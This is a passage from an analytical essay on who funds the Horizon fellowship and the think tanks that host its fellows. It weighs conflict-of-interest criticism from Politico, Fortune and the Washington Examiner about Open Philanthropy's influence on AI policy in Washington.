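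A fellow's salary is very small compared with these sums. At 2023 rates, a fellow cost Horizon about $120,000 a year, including the health payment, so the two CSET grants would have paid for roughly 800 years of a fellow's work. CSET depended on Open Philanthropy for almost all of its money. If Open Philanthropy had wanted to influence CSET, the prospect of losing the next grant would have been far more effective than the presence of a few early-career researchers.

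RAND does much of its work for government, so it presumably depends less on Open Philanthropy. But Politico reported that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both Open Philanthropy grants at his own discretion. Nobody has identified a Horizon fellow at CNAS, so there is no known case there of Open Philanthropy paying both the institution and a member of its staff.

### Who pays Horizon

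Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but didn't answer when the reporter asked what share of its current money came from there. Tax records suggest that all of Horizon's 2022 income did. Civic Intelligence, a website that publishes nonprofits' tax data, lists that income as $11,937,990. Grantable, a database of charitable grants, lists $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, a foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna run, and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The two grants add up exactly to Horizon's reported income. Grantable and the Washington Examiner date the Good Ventures grant to 2023, probably because the donor and Horizon recorded it in different years.

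The Examiner also reports $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy. This seems to be separate, since Open Philanthropy set it aside for the first cohort and Horizon's 2022 income could not have included it. If so, Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations have provided nearly $15 million in all.

Horizon spent only $222,005 in 2022. In 2023 it took in about $4.4 million and spent about $4.2 million. So when Politico's article appeared, most of Horizon's reserves probably still came from the launch grant, even if newer income was covering its running costs.

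Horizon's listed donors changed in 2024, though the people behind the money may not have. Of the $13.1 million that Horizon received that year, $7.5 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor recommends grants and the charity pays them. The tax filing names the charity, not the donor, so the public can't tell who provided about five-sixths of Horizon's income in 2024, or how many people did. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which Grantable credits with $6.5 million, works the same way.

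The donors Grantable does identify gave much less, including the Packard Foundation ($75,000) and the US arm of Giving What We Can ($104,741), the organisation behind the 10% pledge. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also names the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund as a supporter. Filings appear late, so the donors for 2025 and 2026 aren't yet public.

The grants that Grantable lists for 2022 to 2024 add up to $30.1 million, slightly more than the $29.4 million that Horizon reported as income, so at least one entry must be wrong or belong to another year. By Horizon's own figures, Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations gave at least 41% of the total. Horizon ended 2024 with $20 million in assets, enough for nearly four years of spending at that year's rate. It could now refuse a donor's demands and survive the loss of the money, which would have been very difficult in 2022.

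### The personal ties

Matheny was CSET's founding director, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and then took over RAND. The Washington Examiner reported that he once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had also spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI.

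The Examiner presents the two former CSET jobs as ties to effective altruism. A former employer is weak evidence of what anyone believes, but these jobs help explain where the fellowship found its first hosts. The first call for applicants, from Open Philanthropy, named two think tanks where fellows might work, CSET and Brookings.

Politico didn't mention the tie closest to an actual fellow, Helen Toner's seat on Horizon's board. Horizon's 2022 tax return, as Civic Intelligence reproduces it, lists her as the board's unpaid secretary. She was then on CSET's staff and later wrote the Lawfare article with Burtell. Only one of the board's three voting members counted as independent. This was presumably Toner, since the other two ran Horizon, which would mean that the only independent director of the organisation that paid fellows worked for a think tank that received them. The return doesn't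 show whether Toner was still on the board when Burtell arrived, and nothing suggests that the connection got Burtell the post. The return describes a conflict-of-interest policy for selecting applicants but doesn't mention one for matching them with hosts.

### Present harms and future catastrophes

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on existential dangers would draw lawmakers away from problems AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction". He added that Congress has little patience for technology policy and might pass one law on AI before moving on, so the risks it heard about first could be the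 only ones it dealt with.

Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesperson for RAND, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. That is true of analysts, but Venkatasubramanian's concern was about Congress. Tessa Baker, a spokesperson for CSET, said some of its researchers emphasised present harms. The fellows' work partly supports this. Burtell and Toner opened their article by discussing false accusations of fraud, and Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that other fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa.

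Events have weakened both sides' positions a little. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-2026, so it can't have used up its one chance to legislate by focusing on catastrophic risks. Models that can hack software have made some of those dangers look less like science fiction. But Raji's objection doesn't depend on the catastrophic risks being imaginary. A think tank that receives $5.5 million to study advanced AI will hire people to do that, even if faulty benefit systems are doing more harm at the time.

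### Whether the funder stood to gain

Raji also worried about a proposal to require companies to get a government licence before developing advanced AI. She thought only a few companies could meet the conditions, so licensing would protect them from competition. Open Philanthropy had links to two companies likely to benefit, OpenAI and Anthropic. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

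Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, answered that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also argued that licensing would burden the companies with the most powerful models but not smaller companies. Venkatasubramanian thought it would instead put today's leaders in the best position. Both could be right, because a licence might cost the leaders money now and make it harder for others to catch up later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing four months earlier, which is awkward for the critics.

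Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. This addresses the suspicion of personal greed, but it also means the grantmaking grows if Anthropic prospers. That link has since become more important. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, depends on two stock market listings for its next $40 billion a year. Such a grantmaker has a stake in the success of AI companies even if none of its staff own shares.

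The licensing proposal made no progress. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a later Politico article, quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, calling licensing "the wrong path". Obernolte had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair, wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. Even if Open Philanthropy's network was as powerful as its critics feared in 2023, it lost this argument to other lobbyists.

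### Fellows who may help to write laws

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that fellows in Congress shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft bills or brief lawmakers where the funder might gain. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest and described it as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress. That description overstates the case, since Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker with ties to AI companies, not a company itself. But the fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI, and Blumenthal was preparing a plan for AI licences at the time. His spokesperson wouldn't say whether the fellow was working on it.

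Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that people who have worked at big AI companies don't necessarily support them, and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there. Senate offices mostly replied that they supervised their fellows. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said that senior aides oversaw his office's fellow and that the senator decided policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act and later joined the committee's permanent staff.

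Days after Politico's article, Lazzaro (2023) pointed out in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that the arrangement is legal and that energy, pharmaceutical and banking companies also try to influence policy. Five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than 20 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first fellows. Zwetsloot uses the same imbalance to defend the programme, arguing that government needs its own experts so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it.

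David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from, and asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group funding foreign policy experts for congressional offices through a seemingly separate foundation. Lazzaro likewise wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. Much of the information was public, since Politico found several placements on Horizon's own website. But a lawmaker who reads a fellow's memo is unlikely to look up who funds the fellow, and the growth of donor-advised funds among Horizon's donors has made Skaggs' complaint harder to answer than it was in 2023.

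In 2025 the Washington Examiner added a possible example, the GAIN AI Act, which would give US customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican whose office had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the bill. The Examiner says many effective altruists favour export controls. Many national security conservatives favour them too. Banks' office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, so any role the fellow had in it is unconfirmed.

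### What changes at a think tank

Stretton and Skaggs were talking about Congress. Their objections apply less strongly to think tanks, because a researcher at CSET can't insert a sentence into a bill and private donors have always paid for much of what think tanks publish. However, CSET, unlike a senator's office, depended on Open Philanthropy for its budget, so one funder could pay for both the institution and some of its staff.

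Shared funding matters most to someone comparing advice. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, and Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, both testified about long-term AI risks before a Senate subcommittee. A senator could reasonably have taken them for independent experts from unrelated institutions. They may have reached their views independently, but both institutions had received large grants from the same funder, which had a strong interest in the subject. Venkatasubramanian's complaint that the influence was "kind of hidden" applies well to cases like this one.

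The think tanks all denied that donors affected their conclusions. Baker said CSET had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations, and Hiday said RAND's rules prevented any funder from influencing its analysis. Alexa Whaley, speaking for CNAS, said it took no institutional positions and accepted money from many sources for purposes that fitted its mission. Outsiders can't easily check whether a think tank follows such policies. Even if it does, funders can still influence which subjects it studies. Open Philanthropy would not have to ask for a particular finding, since it could fund people who already shared its concerns.

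Politico reported that in April 2023, the month of the $5.5 million grant, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Alstott said that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had already seen the proposal and that it was "not a RAND report", and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday said this was because the proposal wasn't final, and that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. The email shows that a RAND researcher was privately promoting a policy that critics associated with the funder, but not that the grant caused this. Politico describes Alstott as a well-known effective altruist, so he might have written the same proposal without the grant.

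Alstott was not a Horizon fellow, and neither Politico nor the Examiner describes a funder telling a think tank fellow what to study or conclude. The grants, salaries and personal ties are well documented, but the claim that they changed a fellow's work is an inference. Horizon's rule that the host directs the fellow's work is evidence against that claim, but it is weaker evidence when the host has the same funder as Horizon.

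Open Philanthropy had one direct means of pressure in the first round. Fellows needed its approval to serve a second term, so those who wanted another year had some reason not to annoy it. There is no sign that it ever refused a renewal because of a fellow's opinions, and Horizon has since taken over the programme. Horizon told the Chronicle that it refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. That policy should exclude a company that wants a particular bill defeated, but not a foundation that wants more people working on catastrophic AI risk.

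### The choice of fellows

Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that neither screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. Politico contrasted this with a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". By October 2023 the wording about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

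The two statements are compatible, since someone can be interested in catastrophic risks and think most of the warnings about them are exaggerated. But a call that mentions these risks will attract more people who are worried about them than people who aren't. Open Philanthropy's first call went further than the document. It described the programme as a way to help people interested in "our priority areas" and asked for an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society.

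Horizon now advertises more widely, including through university careers offices, though its 2025 call also appeared on effective altruism's opportunities board, as *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views and that some are sceptical of effective altruism. According to the Examiner, some have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments and against burdensome regulation. This suggests that Horizon did not strictly select fellows for belief in effective altruism.

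### Opposition from the right

In 2023 the fellowship's critics were mostly academics and ethics watchdogs who wanted stricter rules for AI companies. By 2026 the loudest critics of effective altruism were in the Trump administration, which wanted fewer rules. That September the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology dangerous, according to Nolan and Forlini. They see the attacks as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before lawmakers act on them.

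Conservative reporting has examined funding in a similar way. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) linked organisations that warn about AI to Anthropic's supporters. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* traced a group that promotes state AI safety laws to former Open Philanthropy staff.

The two sets of critics contradict each other about whom the network serves. Raji feared that its rules would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, while the administration fears that they would slow American companies down. But both would have reason to object to an effective altruist funder paying think tank staff, and the administration could act on that objection. Horizon says some of its alumni work at the Department of War, and RAND does research for the government. A fellow could therefore lose a job, or a think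 tank a contract, because of a known connection with effective altruism.

Horizon also has partners that are harder to attack from the right. In August 2026 it held a three-day workshop in Washington for people considering careers in AI policy, according to Harvard University's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). The right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation co-hosted the workshop.
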